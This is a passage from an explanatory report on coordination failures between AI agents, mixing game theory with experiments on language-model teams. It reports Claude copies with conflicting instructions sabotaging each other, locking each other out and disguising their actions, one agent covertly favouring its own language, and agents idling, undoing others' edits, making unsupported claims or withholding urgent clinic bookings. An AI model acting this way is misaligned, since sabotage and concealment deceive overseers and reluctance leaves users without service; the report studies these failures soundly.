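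The drawback is that a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility. Suppose a flexible agent accepts either Bach or Stravinsky, and an insistent one accepts only its own favourite. Ignoring the rounds they lose while searching, their average payoffs per round are:

| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on Stravinsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
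| **First agent insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Insisting on the outcome it considers fair serves an agent better than being flexible if its partner is flexible, but worse if its partner also insists. The principals therefore face a new bargaining problem when they decide how flexible to make their agents. If both make their agents insist before they can see the other's choice, both get nothing.

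Accepting several standards of fairness still helps. If a principal would otherwise insist on one standard, its agent can add a second to use only as a last resort. The agent then loses little against a flexible partner and avoids getting nothing against an insistent one. But partners that learn of the last resort have a reason to hold out for it.

### Making a clash less costly

Another approach reduces the damage the disagreement can do without resolving it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each sends a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives will bring one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

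If the countries knew how their representatives would handle the dispute, they could look for a settlement that was better for both. But each may expect to win, and then no fixed settlement will appeal to both. Each also has an incentive to claim that it expects to win, even if it doesn't.

The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as though it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices. Only the real consequences change:

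| What the representatives do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs under the new instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country can lose from this, and both gain if there would otherwise have been a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. It is safe because the countries don't need to know, or agree on, how likely each row is.

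The argument assumes that the instructions are binding and visible to both sides, and that each applies only if the other side gives the matching instruction. Without this last condition, one country could send an army against an unarmed opponent. The argument also assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, that removing such options does not affect their other choices, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

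The last assumption is questionable for language models, whose choices can depend on how a game is described. As mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 followed a red arrow instead of choosing the lever that paid more. An agent might also realise that a clash is now harmless and make more demands than it would have with an army. If the first representative demands the desert when neither would have done so before, the second country's payoff falls from 1 to 0, and the change is no longer safe for it. Principals could test for this by having their agents play both versions many times.

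*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) extends the idea to principals who do have definite expectations. Their agents first make their usual choices and, if these clash, "renegotiate" to an outcome that is better for both. In the example of the shared machine, agents that demanded 50 and 75 hours could each give up half of the 25-hour excess and end with 37.5 and 62.5. But the fallback needs careful design, because with this one the second agent could get 72.5 hours by demanding 95.

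When players have no harmless substitute for a clash, they may be able to replace the damage with a payment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider two drivers who get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers agree to make their choices on paper and then both swerve in reality. If only one swerves on paper, that driver pays the other 2, so they end up with 1 and 5. If neither does, each pays 12 to an outsider and ends up with 3 − 12 = −9, as in a real crash.

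The outsider pays for this arrangement in advance. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver refuses to swerve one time in six, so both refuse with probability 1/36. The outsider then receives 24, so the arrangement is worth 2/3 to the outsider on average. If the drivers sell it for 2/3 and split the money equally, each is 1/3 better off whatever happens. This requires that the drivers learn nothing from the price that changes how they play, and that they can commit to the payments.

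Principals still have to agree on which safe improvement to use. In the desert example, they could replace war with an outcome worth 2 to one country and 0 to the other. Both would prefer this to the −3 they get from war, but each would want the 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements available in more of their randomly generated games but tended to make choosing among them harder. If the principals fail to choose, they are no worse off than before.

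### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested what Claude models do when their instructions conflict and they have no prior agreement on how to resolve the conflict. In an experiment published in August 2026, it gave three copies of one model access to the same application, whose server program was written in Python. It told one copy to rewrite the program in Go, another in Rust and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

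With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work, shut one another out and disguise what they were doing. Their mistake resembles the one in Stastny and colleagues' coin game, because each agent thought it was under attack when another was only following its own instructions.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The fourth group contained episodes that never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

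The figure for Mythos 5 makes its behaviour look gentler than it was, because in some episodes one agent won by force before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic concluded that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can be quicker to use force.

Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled their disagreement over which language to use with a tournament that compared how well the program ran in each. In one episode, the Rust agent expected to win such a contest and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others while favouring Rust. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. This is another form of the problem of choosing between the Nash solution and an equal split, since agents can argue sincerely for a fair procedure and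 still prefer it because they expect to win.

### Whether the fight was a coordination failure

The agents' instructions conflicted because only one language could replace Python. Whether the agents also failed to coordinate depends on how their fight ended.

When one agent won by force, it got what it wanted and had no reason to prefer another outcome. Before the conflict, however, three equally matched agents would all have done better to draw lots, which would have given each the same chance of winning without the damage. But an agent that thought it was stronger than the others would have had a reason to refuse.

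The unsettled episodes are better candidates for coordination failures. No agent had secured its own version after four hours, so each would probably have had a better chance with a draw, a tournament or a decision by a human. But an episode counts as a coordination failure only if the agents could have kept to such a settlement. An agent that cared only about its own language would start fighting again after losing the draw, unless something stopped it. The Mythos 5 agents that lost tournaments accepted the result, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 might not have. Anthropic could test this by offering those models a ready-made tournament and seeing whether the losers stopped fighting.

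Whom the agents were working for also matters. If all three instructions came from one company by mistake, the company would probably have wanted the agents to stop and ask which language it preferred. The fight would have harmed the one party they all worked for, and even a truce might have settled on the wrong language. If the instructions came from three different users, two of them lost when their agents conceded. Those users might have preferred a tournament to an endless fight, but they would probably also have wanted a say in its rules.

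## Why messages may not bring agreement

A short conversation seems likely to prevent many of these failures. The drivers on the dirt road could agree to keep right, and the agents writing two halves of a program could agree to use metres. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together. Their town has three good restaurants, worth 3 to each of them if they meet there, and a poor one at the railway station, worth 1. If Susan says she is going to the second restaurant, Roberto can believe her, because she would gain nothing by misleading him. Once he believes her, he will go there too, which gives her a reason to do as she said. Talking also works better here than relying on a focal point, because the station may be the obvious place to meet but would give them only 1 each.

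Economists call messages like Susan's cheap talk, because they cost nothing and bind nobody. The argument that cheap talk prevents coordination failures makes at least five assumptions:

1. The message arrives.
2. The sender knows that it arrived, the receiver knows that the sender knows, and so on.
3. Both agents understand it in the same way.
4. The receiver believes it.
5. The agents realise that they have something to settle.

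### The two generals

Computer scientists have studied the first two assumptions since the 1970s. In their standard example, two generals camp on opposite sides of a valley and can defeat the enemy below only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes attacking at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the proposal arrived. The second sends a confirmation but won't attack without knowing that it arrived. If the first general confirms the confirmation, the first general can't be sure that this message arrived either.

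No number of messengers can remove it, as the following argument shows:

1. Suppose a plan guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone. Of all the cases in which they attack together, take the one in which the fewest messages arrive.
2. The general who sent the last of these messages gets no sign that it arrived, and so would attack even if the enemy had captured the messenger.
3. The other general must then attack without the message too, or the first would be attacking alone.
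4. They would therefore attack together with one message fewer. This contradicts step 1, unless the number of messages was already zero.

So under any plan with this guarantee, the generals either never attack or would attack even if no messenger got through. Such a plan is useless if only one of them can see whether the enemy is weak. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

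The generals lack common knowledge of the plan. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each messenger who gets through adds one of these levels, but no finite number of messengers can supply them all. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) credits Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses with first analyzing the problem in these terms, in 1990.

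The proof rules out only guaranteed agreement. If the enemy captures each messenger with probability 0.1 and the first general sends five at once, the chance that none arrives is 1 in 100,000, a risk most generals would probably accept.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that a small risk of losing messages can prevent coordination even between players who would accept a small risk of failure. In the earlier interface game, the old interface is worth 1.5 and the new one is worth 2 if both agents adopt it, so each agent needs to be more than 75% confident that the other will adopt it too. Suppose the new interface is ready with probability 0.49, a figure borrowed from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, and is worth nothing if it isn't ready.

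Only the first agent can see whether the interface is ready. If it is, the first agent's software automatically sends a message. The second agent's software automatically confirms it, the first agent's software confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses 1% of messages, so the exchange runs to about 100 messages on average before one goes missing. Each agent sees how many messages its own software sent, and then chooses an interface. They can reason as follows:

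1. If the new interface isn't ready, the first agent keeps the old one.
2. Suppose the second agent receives nothing. Either the interface isn't ready (probability 0.51) or the first message went missing (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The first possibility is about 100 times as likely, so the second agent keeps the old interface.
3. Suppose the first agent has sent one message and received no reply. Either its message went missing (0.01) or the reply did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that the second agent received the message is therefore just under 50%. If it didn't, it will keep the old interface, as step 2 showed. The first agent needs 75% confidence, so it keeps the old interface too.
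4. Suppose the second agent has received one message, replied, and heard nothing more. Its reply is slightly more likely to have gone missing than the next message from the first agent. If the reply did go missing, the first agent is in the position described in step 3 and will keep the old interface. So the second agent does the same.
5. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

The agents therefore keep the old interface even after exchanging 100 messages, and get 1.5 each instead of 2. *Faulty Communication* shows that the result also holds with more realistic timing, and in larger groups whose members meet in public but never all at once.

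Hardly anybody would behave this way. Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that a player who had seen 17 messages go through would still play safe. To do so, an agent has to reason step by step from the case where no messages arrive, and expect its partner to do the same. If it expects its partner to adopt the new interface after two or three confirmations, it should adopt too once it has seen a few more than that. Doubt about whether the last message arrived then matters only when the exchange breaks off near the partner's cut-off, which rarely happens on a network this reliable.

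The agents can also solve the problem by confirming less. If the first agent sends one message and the second never replies, the first is 99% sure that the message arrived. Adopting is then worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 on average to the first agent, provided the second adopts whenever it receives the message. That is more than 1.5, and the second agent has no reason to deviate either. In the original version, the exchange could end only when a message was lost, so an agent that got no reply always had good reason to suspect that its own last message, rather than the reply, had been lost.

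Dov Monderer and Dov Samet set out a general condition in 1989. Agents can do without common knowledge if everyone is more confident of the relevant fact than the risky choice requires, everyone is also that confident that everyone else is, and so on. A single unconfirmed message meets this condition at a confidence level of 99%. The endless exchange gives the agents many levels of certain knowledge, but the last sender's confidence in the next level is always just below 50%. The required confidence also depends on the stakes. If the old interface were worth only 0.5, the risky choice would require only 25% confidence, and the agents could coordinate even with endless confirmations.

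Unreliable delivery seems manageable for most AI agents. A shared channel nearly provides common knowledge if every agent reads it before acting and knows that the others do too. In practice, agents may leave messages unread, which is harder to fix with a better network.

### Promises that anybody would make

The next difficulty arises even if every message arrives. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a stag hunt in which a promise to take the risk should carry no information. Farrell and Rabin present it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope:

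| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis plans to hunt stag, she wants Calliope to hunt stag too, because she gets 9 instead of 0. If she plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she has the rabbits to herself and gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore promise to hunt stag whatever she planned. Calliope knows this, so the promise should not change her mind. She still needs to be more than 7/8 sure that Artemis will hunt stag before doing so is worth the risk. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes John Harsanyi as saying that this argument helped persuade him to abandon payoff dominance.

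Farrell and Rabin use two tests to judge whether a listener should believe a message about the speaker's plans. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the stated plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Susan's message about the restaurant passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma fails both, because the speaker wants the listener to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do, and would then do better by defecting.

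Artemis's promise is self-committing, because if she expects Calliope to believe it, her best choice is to keep it. It is not self-signalling, because she would want Calliope to believe it even if she planned to break it. Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate, since trust between them can sustain itself. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether Artemis speaks before or after deciding what to hunt. A message sent after she decides can only be an attempt to influence Calliope, but one sent before may also affect her own choice.

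### What messages did for people

In the 1992 stag hunt experiment described earlier, Cooper and colleagues also let some players send messages. The safe option always earned 800 points, so unlike Artemis, a cautious player gained nothing by misleading anyone. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, repeated this game and compared it with one that had the temptation Aumann described. In the second game, a player who chose the safe option got 900 if the other took the risk and 700 if not. Charness used three versions of Aumann's game. The percentages show how often both players took the risk:

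| Experiment | Cautious player gains by misleading the other | No messages | One player announces | Both announce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooper and colleagues | no | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | no | 2% | not tested | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | yes | 5.5% | not tested | 18.5% |
| Charness | yes | 16% | 86% | not tested |

Clark and colleagues' results support Aumann. Players announced the risky option about equally often in both games. When both players had announced it, both took it 93% of the time in the first game but only 25% of the time in the second. In the second game, messages also increased the share of rounds in which one player took the risk alone, from 27% to 47%.

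Charness's experiment supports Farrell and Rabin. Students in Barcelona wrote their intentions on slips of paper before choosing. Senders promised to take the risk 95% of the time, and 94% of them kept the promise. Honesty alone does not explain this, because in a prisoner's dilemma most senders promised to cooperate but only about one in ten did.

The payoffs do not explain why the two experiments had different results. When Charness used the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' second game, both players took the risk in 84% of rounds. Charness suggests that messages may be harder to interpret when both players send them at once, that people may take a written note more seriously than a message on a computer, or that the two groups of students may have had different expectations of their partners. The experiments described here do not distinguish between these explanations.

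Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. When senders had to record their choice before writing the message, and receivers knew this, both players took the risk only 38% of the time. Two of the six groups almost always took the risk, two soon settled on the safe option, and two remained mixed. Schlag and Vida (2015) later developed a formal theory of credible messages that distinguishes talk about future plans from talk about past actions. The timing could matter for language-model agents too, since a partner has more reason to doubt a message written after the agent has chosen its action. A developer can have the agent choose before or after it writes.

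Experiments on language models do not always include the temptation to mislead that Aumann described. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) and *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, each of four agents broadcasts a single word before a stag hunt in which a hare is worth 3 whatever the others do. An agent that plans to hunt a hare has no reason to mislead the others, so success in this game would not answer Aumann's objection. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* does include the temptation, because playing safe is worth 3 if the partner takes the risk and 1 if it doesn't. But an agent in this game needs to be only 1/3 sure that its partner will take the risk, compared with 7/8 in Aumann's game, so it might take the risk itself without believing its partner's promise.

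Honest messages can also lead to the worse equilibrium. In a third game, Clark and colleagues removed any reason to lie by paying a player who chose the safe option 900 points if the other player also chose it and 700 if not. The risky option still paid 1,000 if both chose it. Players announced the risky option only about half the time, and they mostly settled on the safe one. They told the truth and believed each other, but seem to have thought another 100 points was not worth pursuing.

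### When both sides make announcements

If two people meet in a narrow corridor and both say "after you", they still haven't settled who goes first. Farrell and Rabin point out that two announcements can each be believable and still conflict. The problem is worse when the agents prefer different equilibria, as when two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet.

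Crawford's (1998) *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* reports that people playing games of this kind coordinated 41% of the time without messages, 55% when both players announced a plan at once, and 63% with several rounds of such announcements. When only one player could send a message, they coordinated 95% of the time, almost always on the outcome that player preferred. Crawford concludes that it is better for one player to send messages when players need to take different roles, and for both to do so when they need to reassure each other, as in Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt.

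In Farrell's model, extra rounds of talk help only up to a point. As before, a player gets 10 at their own favourite event, 7 at the other's and nothing if they go separately. In each round, both players announce an event, and if they name the same one, they go there. If they never agree, they fall back on the equilibrium in which both choose at random, which gives each about 4.1 on average. With one round of talk, each player should insist on their favourite 67% of the time, and they average 6.1. With two rounds they average 6.8, and further rounds bring the average closer to 7. It never reaches the 8.5 they would average by tossing a coin, because each player is more willing to insist when there is another round to come.

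Matthew Rabin proved in 1994 that with enough rounds of messages, a player can expect at least what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, because they can always give in. That is some reassurance for agents that have time to negotiate. But two cars about to meet may have time for only one message each, and would do better with a rule about which of them sends one.

### The same words and different actions

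Game theory alone does not give words their meaning. Farrell and Rabin note that a job applicant could say "swordfish" to mean high ability and "sauerkraut" to mean low ability, as long as the employer knew the code. It is also an equilibrium for the applicant to babble and the employer to ignore everything the applicant says, but they consider this absurd for people who share a language. People begin with the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

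Language models learn from human writing, so they probably begin with the usual meanings too. But the usual meaning of a sentence often leaves open what an agent will do. Suppose one developer's coding agents write "I'm taking the parser" to mean that nobody else should edit that file until they report back. Another developer's agents use the same sentence to mean that they will send a draft, and that others can keep editing the file in the meantime. An agent of each kind could understand and believe the other's message, and they would still overwrite each other's work. Similarly, two robotaxis might both have a signal for "you go first", but after sending it, one might wait until the other car had passed, while the second might wait two seconds and drive on.

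*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) proves a related result about two agents that have to agree on a number. It is common knowledge that one starts with 0 and the other with 1, but the first agent's choice can't become common knowledge unless the strategy behind it already is. An agent based on a language model usually can't see everything that shapes its partner's strategy.

Agents that meet repeatedly may work out how each other uses words. Crawford describes experiments in which researchers scrambled the labels on messages so that people had no common language. When the players' interests were closely aligned, useful communication usually still developed, though more slowly. Agents that meet only once have to be more explicit. "I won't edit the parser until you post that your tests have passed" is harder to misunderstand than "I'm taking the parser", because it names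 an action and the event that ends it.

### When the public record differs from the choices

*Be Careful Who You Trust* tested what happens when the choice other agents see differs from the one an agent made. Groups of up to five agents running on the same model played a stag hunt for up to four rounds. They took turns to speak, and each reported its choice, its confidence and a one-sentence reason. In the main version, each agent that chose stag got 4 if at least three of the five did so, and nothing otherwise. Choosing hare always got 2. Agents were asked to help the group reach the best equilibrium and to consider whether they trusted the others.

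The researchers secretly "corrupted" some of the agents. The simulation reversed every choice these agents made and had the same model write a new reason to match. Later speakers saw only the altered report, and the reversed choice counted as the agent's decision. The hunt succeeded 97% of the time with one corrupted agent out of five, but only 12% of the time with four.

Most of this fall came directly from the simulation reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the simulation reverses four of them, only one stag hunter is left. Judged by the agents' original choices, the success rate fell much less, from 97% to 78%. Anyone who looked only at the final outcomes would conclude that the agents had given up on cooperating, but in most groups at least three of them were still trying.

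The agents did respond to the reports they saw. An agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the earlier reports were for stag than if none were. About 83% to 85% of choices matched simple rules in which an agent uses the public reports to estimate how likely the others are to choose stag, and chooses stag itself if the estimate is high enough. In the five-agent version, the threshold is about a 39% chance for each of the others. Llama-3.1-8B followed the rules about 62% of the time, much less than the other six models.

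Although the paper describes this as corrupted communication, the public reports were accurate about the actions that counted. An agent that saw "hare" was right to expect one more hare hunter, even if the speaker had chosen stag. The experiment is therefore closer to a case of agents' actions going wrong than to one of agents lying. Measuring the effect of false messages alone would require altering the reports while leaving the actions unchanged, which the paper leaves for future work. The experiment also had no comparable five-agent groups without corruption.

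The uncorrupted agents may have been too slow to change course. With four corrupted agents in the group, they averaged 1.44 points per round, when they could have got 2 by always hunting hares. Their willingness to take the risk would have given them an average of 3.03 if the simulation had carried out the same original choices faithfully, but they had no way to find out that it was changing some of them.

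### Questions that nobody asks

The last assumption can fail even when agents have a perfect channel and trust each other completely. Suppose the two agents are writing a program to calculate distances, and one has worked only on code that uses metres and the other only on code that uses feet. Neither sees the unit as a choice, so neither mentions it. They may exchange dozens of messages about file names and deadlines and still produce a program that doesn't work.

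An agent may not know that there are other agents to communicate with, as in Anthropic's experiment with the three programming languages. The copies in that experiment soon suspected one another of sabotage, and a message from a suspected saboteur is harder to believe than one sent before the suspicion arose.

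## Experiments with agents that can talk to each other

To find out how much talking helps, Paliskara and colleagues compared a "talking team" of agents that could message one another with a "silent team" of agents that couldn't, and with a single coordinator that served all the users. In both teams, each user had a separate agent. Of the 77 scenarios, 25 used the shared computing budget described earlier, 3 the queue of code corrections, and 24 the clinic. In the other 25, a group ordered food or booked a restaurant or a trip.

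All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers tested up to five models in each environment, but only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in all four. Their scores, as percentages of the best possible result, were:

| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 talking team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 talking team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
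| Code corrections | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group orders and bookings | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

As before, success in the clinic included rebooking any patient who lost a slot. In the last row, the team succeeded if the final order or booking honoured a particular request from one user.

The coordinator beat the talking team in every row. Silent teams did far worse than talking teams with the shared budget, scoring 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, and they rarely honoured the request in a group order. Messages therefore helped in those two environments, but not enough for talking teams to match the coordinator.

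### A budget that nobody manages

In the budget scenario mentioned earlier, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is only 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs will inform a decision about a product launch on Monday. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, but the later ones add less than the earlier ones. Omar's 40 jobs are routine, and he has told his agent to drop as many as it needs to. Rosa's jobs can wait until Friday. All of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's need 99 million tokens, so a sensible plan would be to run those and cancel the rest.

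If no agent steps in, all the jobs start within 25 minutes, run side by side and use up the budget in a little over five hours. Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs each need 15 hours, so they would stop about a third of the way through, and unfinished jobs don't count. Doing nothing is therefore about the team's worst option, which probably explains why the silent teams scored so low.

Yet many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. As teams that could talk grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever tried to act fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. For Sonnet 5, this means the number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. Some large teams also stopped early. In 96% of runs with sixteen GPT-5.6-terra agents, no agent did anything in the last third of the night.

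One possible reason is that each user does best if the other users' agents make the cuts, and in a larger team it is easier to assume someone else will. Paliskara and colleagues also suspect that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. Their statistical analysis linked the lower scores of larger teams to low participation, to when the agents first acted, and especially to tokens spent on jobs that never finished. The analysis can't show that low participation caused the low scores, partly because teams of different sizes faced different scenarios.

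The researchers then added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless Claude teams at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

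The lead and the coordinator had different instructions, so this result doesn't show that a team with a lead is better than a single agent. The lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have improved just as much. The instruction to rank by value also included a statement that it was normal for some users to get nothing, so a higher total doesn't mean that every user was better off.

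### When a lead makes things worse

In the code-correction scenarios, adding a lead without guidance sometimes lowered a team's score. In the hardest scenario, four corrections need 130 minutes on a single testing machine, but the release closes after 105 minutes. The best plan is to drop the least important correction and merge the other three. Teams whose agents could talk to each other achieved 65% of the value of this plan with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinator achieved 79% with either model. Adding a lead lowered the teams' scores to 38% with Opus 5 and 44% with Sonnet 5.

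Telling the agents the release manager's order of priority helped. Opus 5 agents that knew the order reached 97% without a lead but only 45% with one. Sonnet 5 agents reached only 67% when they knew the order, but 95% when the researchers also told them to drop the last correction on the list. The same extra instruction lowered Opus 5's score to 83%.

Each of these figures for the added instructions comes from only four or five runs, so the differences between the two models could be due to chance. But the results from all three scenarios are consistent with a shared order being important. Among pairs of corrections that a team merged, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator. Each agent could have guessed a reasonable order from the users' messages, but it began with only its own user's message.

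### A clinic where silence worked as well

In the clinic scenarios, each caller has a separate agent, so a team has between 17 and 52 agents. The calendar is full, and an agent can fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment.

One caller is Dennis Ashfold, who is 77 and takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. A dentist has just prescribed an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect, and according to his medical record, he needs a blood test on the day he starts any such medicine. In the easier version, he explains all this when he calls. In the harder version, he asks only to move next week's routine test, which doesn't sound urgent by itself. More than an hour later, his daughter reaches a different agent when she calls about her inhaler, and she mentions the antibiotic only in passing, so her call doesn't sound urgent by itself either.

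As described earlier, the coordinator's lead over talking teams was much larger for the GPT models and Sonnet 5 when facts were scattered like this. With four of the five models, silent teams did about as well as talking teams or better, even though talking teams could share the scattered facts in messages. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and talking teams 69.5%. The exception was GPT-5.6-terra, where talking raised the success rate by only about three percentage points.

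Agents that couldn't talk to each other could still share information, because every agent could read and write notes on patients' records and see the calendar. A note about Dennis's antibiotic stays on his record for whoever opens it next, whereas a message reaches only the agents the sender thinks to contact. That may explain why talking helped so little, but not why it made Opus 5 worse. Perhaps cautious agents sent messages instead of acting, such as by asking about another agent's appointment rather than moving it.

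### Coordination or reluctance

Agents often failed to book patients even when they had all the facts, which suggests that missing information was not the main problem. When Opus 5 agents that could talk to each other failed to book a patient with scattered facts in time, the last agent to act on the case had all the facts 57% of the time. By the end of the morning, some agent had them in 80% of these cases. Sonnet 5's agents were less well informed, and a single agent ever had all the facts for only 47% of the patients they missed. But even when each caller gave all the facts at once, Sonnet 5's agents often offered a place on a waiting list or advice on self-care instead of an appointment.

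Paliskara and colleagues tried three sets of extra instructions. All three told agents not to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day appointment. The best set for Sonnet 5 also told them to act on what one caller said about another patient, and to make the booking before ending the call. With that set, Sonnet 5 teams whose agents could talk to each other rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, and the equivalent Opus 5 teams rose to 95.3%.

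Opus 5 reached between 93.8% and 95.4% with each of the three sets of other instructions that accompanied the rule about same-day appointments, so most of its shortfall seems to have come from reluctance. Sonnet 5 reached 91.8% with the instruction to act on what callers said, but 82.9% when that instruction was replaced with one about searching the calendar less. This suggests about a third of the improvement depended on passing information between cases.

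Coordinators running on the same models were less reluctant, so the reluctance may have had something to do with coordination. In Dennis's scenario, a coordinator managed all six of the routine appointments that could make way for urgent patients. In a team, his agent managed only one, and it would have had to move a colleague's booking to use any of the others. The opening instructions also told team agents to check before taking anything a colleague was holding, and to "talk to the other desks rather than around them". The coordinator had no colleagues and no such instruction. An agent that would readily move its own booking may hesitate to move someone else's, so dividing the work may have produced some of the caution.

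Giving the coordinator the same three instructions would help separate the two explanations. If its success rate also rose to about 95%, caution would account for most of the failures in both arrangements, and little of the original gap would remain once agents knew what they were allowed to do. Paliskara and colleagues did not run this test. They also chose scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time, which may have made the coordinator look somewhat better.

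### Messages that arrived too late

Group orders show more clearly how communication can fail. In one scenario, four colleagues share a dinner budget of $92. Darius has coeliac disease, and the restaurants' special gluten-free meals are expensive. According to a note in his agent's files, he doesn't want the group's money spent on one, because two ordinary side dishes that contain no gluten will do. An order that follows his wishes and gives everyone else a full meal costs $91.90. His agent has to pass on his wishes before another agent places the order, and the agents have 21 minutes.

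Across all the scenarios and four models, an agent sent the request to the agent that made the final decision in 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking. But the message was in the deciding agent's context when it decided in only 47% to 67% of those runs. The software delivered messages between turns, so an agent could place the order mid-turn while the message was still waiting. The usual argument for cheap talk assumes that a message arrives, but here it also had to arrive before the decision.

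Orders complied with the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in the agent's context, compared with 19% to 36% when it wasn't. Late messages probably explain much of the failure, but not all of it. Even if every agent had read the request in time, we would expect success rates of at most 68%, well below the coordinator's 88% with Opus 5.

Some of the remaining failures may come from agents undoing one another's changes. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one edit went against the user's request, for example by removing the dish the user had asked for. One run with Sonnet 5 had 519 such edits. Agents running on the Claude models also made unsupported claims about somebody in more than half of runs. The evidence of unsupported claims is weaker, because Opus 5 identified them and the researchers didn't compare its judgements with people's. They also didn't establish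 that either behaviour caused the low scores.

To test possible fixes, the researchers took runs in which Claude teams had failed and ran them again. The percentages show how often the new run honoured the request:

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
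| The same block, plus notes on each dish and approval by each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Many failed runs succeeded on a second try without any change, so the first row is the baseline for the others. Blocking orders until the agent had read its messages gained 28 percentage points over that baseline with Opus 5 and 32 with Sonnet 5. Naming a lead made no difference. Unlike the lead in the budget scenarios, this one had only one new job, pressing the button, and could still press it too early.

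Written rules seem to have helped less than the block did. When the researchers told agents not to order until everyone had something in the cart, and not to change other people's dishes without permission, the success rate in new runs rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5. But more than 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items came before that person's agent had sent any message, and so without the required permission.

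### Pairs of coding agents

The time limit might explain the failures in the group orders, where agents had only minutes to act. *CooperBench* gave agents more opportunity to explain themselves. In each of its 652 tasks, either one agent adds two features to a program, or two agents add one each, working on separate copies of the code and messaging each other as they work. Software then merges the two copies and tests both features.

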